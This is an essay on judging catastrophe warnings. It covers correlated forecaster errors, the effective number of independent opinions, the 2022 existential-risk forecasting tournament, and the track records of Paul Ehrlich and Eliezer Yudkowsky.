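Research should then remove much of the error. If each specialist produces an independent estimate with an error of half an order of magnitude, and gives it four times the weight of the first impression, the combined estimate will typically be only about twice the true value. But a specialist who spends a career looking for support for the first impression may not improve on it at all.

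News coverage can add another round of selection. Suppose twelve specialists make estimates with independent errors of half an order of magnitude and no remaining bias from how they entered the field. If a newspaper interviews only the most worried of them, the figure it prints will typically be about six times too high.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Self-selection could produce this gap, but so could knowledge, because people who understand a real danger should be more worried about it than people who don't. So we can't tell from the gap alone how much to discount the experts' estimate.

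It would help to know what the specialists thought before they began. The house-price researchers had a good comparison because they assigned some houses at random, and an institute could similarly assign new researchers to dangers without asking which ones worried them. Without such assignment, the alarm of a virologist who entered the field to study crop diseases and became worried by what she found is better evidence than the alarm of one who was already worried as a student. A listener should also look for specialists who became less worried. titotal suspects that people with low estimates may leave organisations where most of their colleagues are very worried, and a survey of the remaining staff would then miss them.

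## Errors shared across one source's warnings and among different forecasters

The evaluator in titotal's simulation made an independent error about each threat, so overrating one made the evaluator no more likely to overrate the next. Real people's errors often have a common cause. A virologist who believes that governments bungle every emergency will expect floods, germ attacks and power cuts all to turn out badly, and if she is wrong about governments, she has probably overrated all of them. A shared bias is an error that pushes all of a source's estimates in the same direction. Different forecasters can also share an error. For example, ten forecasters who learned from the same textbook may all repeat a mistake in it.

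### What one bad estimate implies about the next

It helps to measure errors in powers of ten. An estimate that is 100 times too high has an error of 2, and one that is ten times too low has an error of −1. Each error has two parts:

error = shared bias + independent part

The shared bias is the same for every danger the source assesses, while the independent part is different each time. Suppose both follow bell curves centred on zero. The error correlation, ρ, between any two of the source's estimates is then the fraction of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) that comes from the shared bias:

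ρ = variance of shared bias / (variance of shared bias + variance of independent part)

Suppose the virologist once estimated the chance that a solar storm would shut down the world's power grids for a year, and better measurements later showed that her figure was 100 times too high, an error of 2 orders of magnitude. The best guess for the error in her next estimate is ρ × 2 orders of magnitude. If ρ is 0.5, a listener should expect that estimate to be ten times too high. If ρ is 0.1, the expected error is only a factor of about 1.6. Her error about solar storms can therefore affect how much credence to give her warning about a virus, because both estimates depend on how she arrives at numbers.

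These are only central guesses. If her errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the chance that her next estimate isn't too high is still 12% at ρ = 0.5 and 42% at ρ = 0.1.

More bad estimates make a stronger case. If n earlier estimates have a known average error, the expected error in the next one is:

expected error = average past error × nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Earlier estimates, each 100 times too high | Next estimate too high by, if ρ = 0.1 | Next estimate too high by, if ρ = 0.5 |
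|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 10 times |
| 5 | 5 times | 46 times |
| 20 | 24 times | 80 times |

When ρ is low, one bad estimate is probably just a bad estimate, but twenty in the same direction are hard to explain without a bias. (A listener who really saw twenty should also wonder whether ρ was as low as 0.1.)

The calculation requires an error of known size, and the absence of a catastrophe doesn't establish one. Even if the virologist was right to put each of her 20 warnings at 1%, none of the 20 catastrophes might happen. To use the formula against her, a critic needs estimates that later research corrected, as observations of white dwarfs corrected fears about colliders. Most lists of failed warnings contain very few such estimates.

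A listener who already distrusts her should also adjust only for the error he didn't expect. Suppose he assumes her figures are ten times too high, and one turns out to be 100 times too high. At ρ = 0.5, he should now expect the next to be about 32 times too high. If he divided by ten for his old suspicion and by another ten for the new evidence, he would count part of the bias twice.

The right value of ρ depends mostly on how the source makes her estimates. Her errors will have a lot in common if she bases every number on how frightening the danger seems, and much less if she uses impact craters for asteroids and laboratory records for germs. ρ can also differ between pairs of warnings, since her estimates for an escaped virus and an engineered one probably share several assumptions that her estimate for asteroids lacks.

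A large bias shared by all of a forecaster's figures does less damage to their ranking than to their total. If every figure is ten times too high, the worst danger on her list is still the worst, but a government that used the figures to set its total budget could waste a great deal of money.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best place to look for shared bias, because the same people estimated many dangers. From June to October, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. They first answered alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing what other teams had said. They wrote more than five million words of explanation, and the organisers offered bonuses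 for persuasive arguments and for predicting other people's forecasts well.

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview about the results with Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. A "catastrophe" here means an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. In each row about a particular danger, the experts are specialists in that danger.

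| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost the same | 1 |

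Karger had thought the experts might be more worried about everything, perhaps because they were worse at handling small probabilities. The last row counts against that, because experts who multiplied every small risk by seven should have inflated the asteroid risk too.

This is a weaker test than it looks, because anyone estimating the risk from asteroids can start from the record of past impacts, which leaves little room for temperament to affect the estimate. AI and nuclear war have no such record of extinctions, and the experts and superforecasters differed by similar factors on those two risks. So the experts could share an upward bias that affects only estimates made without such a record, or the superforecasters could share a downward one.

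According to a reader's comment on the published results, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out, so the experts who finished may differ from those who started.

### Correlated estimates and correlated errors

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also reports that tournament participants' estimates of risk were highly correlated across topics. People who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for germs and nuclear war.

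The true risk from nuclear war is the same for everybody, so when two participants disagree about it, the difference between their estimates is the difference between their errors. The correlation therefore shows that some participants tend to estimate higher or lower than others across topics, but it doesn't show whose estimates are closer to the truth. The worried participants may have been too high on everything, or the relaxed ones too low, and an error that all 169 shared would not affect the correlation.

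A worried person who gives high estimates for many dangers isn't necessarily wrong, because the dangers can share causes. A war between great powers would make nuclear attacks more likely, and could lead governments to develop germ weapons or rush out untested AI systems. Someone with good reason to expect such a war ought to give high estimates for all three risks. In a later project, participants who were worried about AI named a war between major powers before 2030 as one of the events that would most change their estimate of the risk from AI.

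When a listener finds a mistake in one of a source's warnings, the mistake's cause is a better guide to revising the others than any general value of ρ. If the virologist overrated the nuclear danger because she overestimated the chance of a great war, the listener should also lower her estimates for germs and AI, to the extent that they depend on that chance. If she had misread one report about missile silos, those estimates can stay the same.

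Some of the correlation may just reflect how people use numbers. When the organisers put the extinction questions to members of the public, answers given as odds (one in so many) were about six orders of magnitude lower than answers given as percentages. Perhaps someone who means "very unlikely" writes 1% on one form and one in a million on another. A person with that habit will give too high a number for every remote danger when asked for percentages. An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, since most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could be much smaller and still matter (three orders of magnitude is still a factor of a thousand).

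#### A difference in worldview

Karger suggests that people disagree about how fragile the world is. In his example, people who think the Cold War came close to ending in nuclear catastrophe may also be more worried about AI, even though that belief has nothing to do with computers.

A follow-up project led by his colleague Josh Rosenberg brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to look for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. They argued for about eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The two sides came to understand each other's arguments fairly well but barely changed their estimates. They also considered dozens of questions that would be answered by 2030. By their own predictions of how they would react,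 the answer to the best single question would close the gap by only about one percentage point.

Different expectations about AI's abilities can't explain much of this disagreement. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields. When the question covered a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, the sceptics' estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. So most of the sceptics' confidence was about timing, which fits a general belief that the world changes slowly and adapts.

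But the organisers chose the participants for their extreme views, and the worried ones were recommended by people connected with effective altruism, a movement that takes these risks seriously. One would expect groups chosen this way to differ in outlook. The project is good evidence that the disagreement is about more than next year's AI models, but it can't show how much of the correlation in the whole tournament comes from worldview.

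### What the answers so far reveal

A bias towards high probabilities should eventually show up as errors on questions whose answers are known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no link between forecasters' accuracy and their long-run risk estimates, which is evidence against a general bias in either direction. Forecasters could still be biased about remote catastrophes alone, because very few of the 38 questions answered so far were about those.

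Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that there is such a bias. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence to confirm what they believe, and who do so more freely when no result that could embarrass them is due soon. Professional economic forecasters show a milder version of the pattern. Their ranking from most optimistic to most pessimistic changes less between two distant horizons than between two near ones, because people rely on their general outlook when they have less current news to go on.

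The participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave lower estimates of catastrophe from every source. This is rather weak evidence about the dangers. Better judges may worry less, but a person whose views are near the middle can also predict other people well just by assuming they agree with him.

On AI progress, the errors were in the opposite direction. Systems scored much higher than forecasters expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts had assigned these results probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, and superforecasters had assigned them 9%, 7% and 20%. Across these three results and the gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, the average probability was about 25% for experts and 10% for superforecasters.

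These four surprises weren't independent, since a single fact, that AI was improving faster than expected, largely explains all four. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to one. Counting them as one surprise of average size favours the experts by about three to one. The right figure is somewhere between, and it applies to judgements of AI progress rather than of whether AI will kill people.

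The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had also expected more change than the superforecasters on AI, where that made them more accurate. A shared tendency to expect change would produce this pattern, though different specialists answered the two sets of questions and a few results can't establish a general tendency. Overall, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate.

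#### The bias of people who dismiss every danger

Predicting that nothing would change beat the tournament's individual forecasters, and someone who dismisses every danger follows much the same rule. He will have an excellent record for years, but all his errors will be in the same direction. Anyone who had applied the rule to the Olympiad would have been confidently wrong.

The model of shared bias applies to a source who understates risks just as it does to an alarmist. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. The Shuttle retired in 2011 after two losses in 135 flights, or about one in 68, so the managers' figure was roughly 1,500 times too low. At ρ = 0.5, a listener should expect the next risk estimate from the same managers to be nearly 40 times too low. People who keep lists of failed warnings rarely record failed reassurances as well, so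 they seldom can make this correction.

### Thorstad's case that the estimates are exaggerated

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that many leading estimates of existential risk are too high. He makes this case one risk at a time in *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series on his blog, Reflective Altruism.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave climate change a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Thorstad examined this estimate first. He went through the ways warming might cause such a catastrophe and found that the science didn't support so high a figure. John Halstead, a researcher sympathetic to Ord's general outlook, reviewed the climate literature in 2022 and put the risk at around 1 in 100,000. He thought it came mainly from indirect effects such as war.

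Thorstad then criticised a 2021 report on AI by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for offering too little support for one of its main premises, that capable AI systems with badly chosen goals would tend to seek power. Later essays in the series discuss engineered pandemics, for which Ord's figure is 1 in 30. Thorstad thinks the published arguments for numbers like this are thin. It would be very hard to make and spread a germ that killed everyone, including people in remote places, and few groups would want to.

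If Halstead is right about climate risk, Ord's estimate of it was 100 times too high, as in the first row of the table. At ρ = 0.5, a listener should then expect Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics to be ten times too high, which would reduce it to 1 in 300. At ρ = 0.1, it would fall only to about 1 in 50. Either would still be an alarming chance of existential catastrophe in a single century, so a reader who accepts Halstead's view of climate risk would still need Thorstad's separate arguments about pandemics to conclude that the pandemic risk is too low to worry anyone.

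One reply to his case is that the factor-of-100 error is the gap between Ord's estimate and Halstead's, and nobody has measured the true risk. Another is that Ord presented his figures as rough. But Ord said they could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and 100 is far outside that range, so if Halstead is right, Ord was also overconfident.

Defenders of the pandemic estimate can say that the public arguments for it are thin because a detailed account of how to kill everyone with a virus would be dangerous to publish. This is a fair explanation, and some biologists do withhold details for this reason. But it doesn't replace the missing argument, because readers who never see the evidence have to trust the people who have seen it, and whether to trust those people's numbers was the original question.

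Thorstad also looked specifically for exaggerated estimates, so his cases don't show how often risk estimates in general are exaggerated. Some estimates have been too low, such as those for the Shuttle. The tournament complicates his argument about AI, because both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The danger may still be overestimated, since capable systems may be easy to control, but the known errors about AI's abilities were all underestimates.

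Thorstad's strongest point is about the burden of proof. Readers shouldn't adopt a risk estimate much higher than the published evidence can support just because a careful person wrote it down. That is a good reason to go back to one's own prior, but not to put the risk near zero, because the published evidence for a near-zero risk may be just as thin.

### How many independent opinions are there?

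When many forecasters assess one danger, ρ is the correlation between two forecasters' errors about that danger, rather than between one forecaster's errors about two dangers.

Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and each has an error with variance σ². If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the error in the forecasters' average has a variance of:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent forecasters would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

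effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published this result in 1985, in a paper on the limits of information from dependent sources. Ten forecasters with an error correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones.

| Forecasters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
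| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

A group's effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the group becomes. At a correlation of 0.5, all 169 people in the tournament would be equivalent to slightly less than two independent forecasters, and adding another thousand like them would hardly help.

Adding a different kind of forecaster helps much more than adding another similar one. Two forecasters whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 provide as much information as 1.8 independent forecasters, the same as ten whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. If AI researchers and historians tend to make different mistakes, a newspaper would do better to ask one of each than to ask ten AI researchers. This assumes that the historian is as accurate as the researchers, which may be false. An inaccurate forecaster can make the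 average worse even if their errors are unusual.

Shared errors can greatly reduce how much a group of warnings should raise credence. Suppose each forecaster is three times as likely to give a warning if the danger is real than if it isn't. Ten independent warnings would have a combined likelihood ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, enough to raise a 1% prior to near certainty. If the forecasters' evidence is normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the combined ratio is only about 7, and the 1% prior rises to about 7%. People who say that "hundreds of experts agree" usually invite readers to treat the experts' judgments as independent, when the calculation with correlated evidence is closer to the truth.

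#### Why forecasters make the same mistakes

Forecasters often work from the same evidence. If ten analysts read one report on laboratory accidents and half the variance in their errors comes from mistakes in the report, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5 even if they never speak to one another. The tournament's background reading on AI listed seven earlier estimates or surveys, four of which gave exactly 5%. The list may have drawn some of the experts towards that figure, although the superforecasters had the same list and gave far lower estimates.

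Deference has a similar effect. If nine forecasters copy a tenth, all ten make the same errors, and the group should count as one opinion. Copying can still be sensible for each of the nine, since the tenth may know more than they do, but it misleads a listener who treats the ten forecasts as independent.

People with a common training may make the same errors even if they haven't relied on the same report, because they use the same models and find the same arguments natural. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This suggests that 80 of the experts provided less independent evidence than 80 people who had come to the subject by different routes would have, though it doesn't show that the experts were wrong.

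Agreement alone is not a sign of shared error, because forecasters also agree when they are all correct. The experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same tiny probability of extinction from natural causes, presumably because both relied on the same long record of asteroids and eruptions. Any mistakes in that record would affect both groups' estimates, but the record is good, so the mistakes are probably small. A listener should ask how reliable the shared evidence is as well as how many people used it.

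#### Measuring the correlation

Estimating ρ properly requires questions whose answers are known, and hardly any exist for global catastrophes. The tournament's shorter-term questions give some idea of shared errors. On carbon capture, the superforecasters' median was 32 times too high and the experts' 60 times. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale gives a forecast 44 times too high, which is worse than the superforecasters' median alone. Both groups were also wrong in the same direction on hydrogen.

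Yet combining forecasts generally helped. According to the 2025 follow-up, the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant, so much of their error must have been independent. The combined forecast may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than extending the current trend.

Language models are easier to measure than people, because they will answer thousands of questions with known answers. In the 2025 paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. Agreement would reach 60% if the two models had a common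 reason for their mistake in 40% of cases and guessed in the rest. That 40% isn't the ρ in Clemen and Winkler's formula, and human forecasters may be more varied than language models. But the more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so choosing the most accurate judges doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

Discussion can make forecasters' errors more correlated. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, which disappointed the organisers, since participants who learned from one another should have moved closer together. But their continued disagreement preserved some of the variety that makes an average useful. If everyone had converged on 2%, the agreement would have looked impressive, but an outsider couldn't have told whether people had shared good evidence or given in to the most confident member of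 the team.

The organisers could have told, because they had collected everyone's estimate before anyone saw the others'. An institute that asks its virologists about a new danger can do the same with little effort by having each write down a figure and the main reason for it before the first meeting.

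## Weighing a person's record against the argument they give

If an institute collects each virologist's reasons along with her figure, a listener can judge her reasons as well as her record. Suppose a virologist who was badly wrong about solar storms a few years ago now argues in detail that a certain virus would spread too fast to contain. A listener who has followed the argument and found it sound has to decide whether her earlier error should still affect credence in her warning.

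### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, argued that once a listener has fully assessed an argument, facts about its author add very little. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If they offer only their word, a listener might reasonably assign the geologist's claim a probability of 90% and the boy's 10%. If both then present equally good, full technical arguments with references that check out, the geologist should have only a slight advantage. His reputation mattered because famous geologists usually have good arguments, and the listener can now assess the arguments directly.

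"Screening off" is a term from probability theory, which Yudkowsky explains with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night should change nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Similarly, if a claim is true there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. So:

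P(claim true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim true | argument)

Anyone with a calculator can check, for example, Kent's correction of the claim that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. His reputation and that of the physicists he corrected therefore make no difference to whether the correction should be accepted.

Most arguments about catastrophes are much harder to check than that. Suppose an argument has ten steps, all of which must be sound. A careful author gets each step right 99% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time. If the listener checks none of the steps, the careful author's argument has a 90% chance of being sound and the careless author's has 35%. If the listener checks six steps and finds no mistakes, the chances rise to 96% and 66%. The two arguments are equally likely to be sound only if the listener checks all ten steps and never overlooks a mistake.

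Yudkowsky accepts several limits of this kind. A good authority is more likely to know about evidence on the other side, which a listener can't learn from hearing only this side. Some steps in an argument also depend on intuitions that took thirty years to acquire. In a comment under the post, he gave global warming as a case where people should not follow his advice, because there are so many relevant observations that trying to check them all would work less well than trying to work out which authority to trust.

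### What a sound argument can leave out

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. What they leave out can matter more. Suppose the virologist cites five laboratory studies that point to danger. Studies of this kind do so 60% of the time if a virus is dangerous and 40% of the time if it isn't, so the five together have a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, in favour of danger. But if she knew of fifteen studies and left out ten that pointed the other way, the full set favours safety by about 7.6 to one. The listener could check every study she cites and find nothing wrong. So one of the most useful things to know about her is whether she has left out awkward results before.

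Her record also matters when the conclusion depends on her judgement. A listener may be able to confirm that the virus spreads through the air and that existing vaccines don't stop it. But if she then puts the chance that somebody will release it within ten years at 5%, that number comes from her sense of how people behave, not from a study. The best evidence of how reliable that sense is would be how her earlier estimates of the same kind turned out.

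Some listeners have good reason to distrust their own assessment of an argument, however carefully they make it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander (2019) calls it a terrible idea to believe a conclusion whenever someone seems to have proved it. He had read crank histories of the ancient world and found them as persuasive as the rebuttals. If false arguments in a field sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his beliefs. He would therefore keep believing mainstream historians even if a new theory of the Bronze Age made complete sense to him.

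Most people have some ability to tell true arguments from false ones in at least some fields. A listener who finds 90% of true arguments convincing, and 60% of false ones, should multiply the odds that an argument is true by 1.5 on finding it convincing, which is a small change. But people overestimate how well they can tell. A later commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that popular cranks do well in debates because their audiences wrongly think they can follow the technical points, and because experts often explain themselves badly. Listeners can also overestimate how well they judge warnings of catastrophe, because they have never seen the events described and may never learn that they judged wrongly.

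Alexander's policy protects people from bad arguments but also shuts out some good ones. People who follow it still have to decide whom to trust.

### Warnings that make their source less credible

A listener who can't judge the argument may still have a view on how likely its conclusion is, and that view affects how far to trust the source. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann analysed this in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In a simple version of their model, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one gives a warning a fixed fraction of the time, whatever the facts are. Suppose that fraction is 10%, and the listener initially thinks the source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable.

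| Credence in the danger before the warning | Credence in the danger after it | Chance that the source is reliable, after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 55% | 50% |
| 50% | 92% | 83% |

In the first row, the warning makes the danger ten times as credible but the source far less credible. The source loses credibility whenever the listener's initial credence in the danger is below 10%, the rate at which an unreliable source would have warned of it anyway. Because of this lost trust, if the source then warns of a second, unrelated danger that the listener also puts at 1%, the listener's credence in it rises only to about 2%.

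So a listener can reasonably trust someone less for issuing many startling warnings, even before any of the predicted dates have passed. This may be the best justification for people's impatience with those who predict many catastrophes. But the 10% in the first row already allows for the possibility that the source is unreliable, so the listener should not lower it again.

This reasoning can fail because it depends on the listener's own prior, which may rest on ignorance. Viennese doctors in the 1840s found it absurd that their unwashed hands were killing women in childbirth, and they thought less of Ignaz Semmelweis for saying so. In experiments, the psychologist Ulrike Hahn and colleagues found that people lower their opinion of a source who makes an unexpected claim. Their simulations show that a listener who starts with a false belief can come to distrust the sources who could correct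 it.

Independent confirmation is a good remedy. If a second source of the same kind gives the warning in the first row without having heard it from the first source, credence in the danger rises to 55% and trust in the first source returns to 50%. Without such confirmation, the listener needs to find out how the first source's earlier claims turned out, because those outcomes don't depend on what he found plausible.

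### Paul Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, began his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by announcing that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments started. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people in that decade. But the world's food supply grew faster than its population, largely because farmers planted new varieties of wheat and rice.

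Ehrlich could not claim afterwards that his warning had prevented the famines, because he had said that nothing could. If he was 95% sure of them and a rival gave them a 10% chance, their absence favours the rival by 18 to one. In 1971 he also said he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000.

A reader in 1968 could have checked much of Ehrlich's argument. The population figures were public, and the arithmetic of exponential growth was correct. But he misjudged how quickly farmers could raise their yields, which few readers could assess. His record therefore counts most against later warnings that depend on similar judgements about how well people will adapt to a shortage, and very little against his work on butterflies.

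How he responded also matters. In 2009 he and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, concluded that its most serious flaw might have been too much optimism. Their conclusion gives little sign that he had changed his method.

The argument over Paul Ehrlich's reputation revived in 2026, after his death, when the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published a tribute. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that the journal called him a "visionary" but left out his support for coercive sterilisation in India. Bolt (2026), in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, was just as indignant in a conservative outlet. Ehrlich still has admirers, and Negative Population Growth's *New NPG Forum Paper Honors Paul Ehrlich's Legacy* (2026) announces a paper that calls for more teaching of ecology. Much of this dispute is about his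 morals. Someone can support cruel policies and still forecast well, so the sterilisation campaign isn't evidence about his accuracy. The campaign does show what can happen when people act on a confident forecast that is wrong.

### How much the bet proved

Many people know Ehrlich's record mainly through a bet. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep overcoming shortages, offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. The loser would pay the change in the basket's price after ten years, adjusted for inflation. By 1990 the prices of all five metals had fallen in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

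The result depended a lot on the starting date. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) repeated the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007, using the same five metals. Ehrlich would have won 61% of the 98 periods, with an average return of 10.5%, and 59% of the 83 twenty-five-year periods. The decade he actually bet on was among the 15 worst for him. Knowledge Problem's *Simon V. Ehrlich, Again* notes that it followed years of soaring prices, so prices had a long way to fall.

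Those 98 periods overlap, however, so one slump can decide many of them, and 108 years contain only ten separate decades. The historian Paul Sabin, who wrote a book about the bet, agrees that Simon was lucky, but Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking* reports that Ehrlich's advantage in such counts comes largely from the collapse in prices after the First World War. An earlier study cited by Kiel and colleagues found that Simon would have won five of the century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a single bet on the whole century. The count is also close for recent starting dates. According to Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), the investor Paul Kedrosky found that Simon would have won eight of the ten bets that began in the 1980s but only four of those that began in the 1990s.

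The bet is therefore weak evidence, but it still counts against Ehrlich. Suppose his theory implied a 90% chance that the metals would rise in price, and someone with no theory used the historical figure of 61%. Prices fell, which had a 10% chance under Ehrlich's theory and a 39% chance under the historical figure, so the result counts against his theory by about four to one. The five metals shouldn't count as five separate failures, since a single recession can lower all their prices. The long-run figures don't fit either man's theory well. Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* describes an analysis by the data scientist Hannah Ritchie, who found that the five metals cost about the same in 2022 as in 1900. World population grew about fivefold in that time, so either Ehrlich's growing scarcity or Simon's growing abundance ought to have been visible in the prices.

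After Ehrlich lost his bet with Simon, he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon new bets on environmental trends from 1994 to 2004, which Simon refused. *Truth Serum*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, discusses a later attempt to score them. Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead over the ten years they proposed, but Simon did better when the researchers extended the period to more recent data. One bet was that fertile cropland per person would shrink. Population growth made that almost certain, but a decline in cropland per person is weak evidence of hunger if each field produces more. Ehrlich could have won that bet and still been wrong about famine, the
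 warning that had made people listen to him.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Yudkowsky, who wrote that argument screens off authority, has warned about AI for more than twenty years, so readers can apply the same test to him. By 2022 he was writing as though AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who had earlier suggested that people end up most worried about the risks that are hardest to study, thought many readers were taking this estimate on trust. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), he urged them to read Yudkowsky's arguments but to give his probability no more weight than that of any other clever person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate was a few per cent.

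Two of his examples are forecasts that clearly failed. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably lead to human extinction. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.

Other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insight and writing an AI that could rapidly improve itself without much computing power. AI has advanced with huge amounts of data and computing power, so that part of his picture looks wrong, though a sudden jump could still come. Garfinkel also thought the early arguments for AI risk had large gaps, and that Yudkowsky's credence in doom at the time, around 50%, was much higher than they could justify. That counts as an error only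 for readers who agree with Garfinkel about the gaps. In later reflections on the post, Garfinkel wrote that he would add caveats to one example about the logic of rational choice, or drop it, because commenters had shown him a more favourable reading.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in a heading and admitted that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. One forum user replied angrily, confident that they could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism. This is a good objection to using the list to measure how often Yudkowsky is wrong. A selected list can still show that a record isn't spotless, which matters if people have been treating it as spotless. Garfinkel thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes.

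The same critic compared the nanotechnology forecast to an old school essay, and pointed out that Yudkowsky's website disowns everything he wrote up to 2001. Garfinkel replied that the forecast was much more than a passing opinion, because it helped motivate the founding of Yudkowsky's research institute. It also closely resembled his present view, since it was an extreme prediction that a new technology would soon kill everyone. Another commenter added that disowning a prediction does not remove it from one's record. That is true, but an error should count for less if its author has learned from it. Garfinkel had looked for a passage where Yudkowsky explained what the nanotechnology mistake taught him about forecasting AI, and found none. The critic then cited an essay in which Yudkowsky mocks "a certain teenaged futurist" and says that in 1999 he knew nothing about putting probability distributions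 on forecasts. This is a kind of admission, but Yudkowsky has since often refused to give dates or probabilities for when advanced AI will arrive, so it is hard to tell whether his forecasting has improved.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that the post left out Yudkowsky's successes. Yudkowsky had identified AI as a serious danger long before most people, and many researchers had since come to agree with much of what he said. Ngo thought that anyone who pursues new ideas will have a mixed record, and that most people with cleaner records have never made a large claim. In 2022 Yudkowsky also gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected smoother progress, gave it 8%. AI met that standard in time, which favours Yudkowsky by two to one. Both gave it a higher chance than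 the forecasting tournament's superforecasters did.

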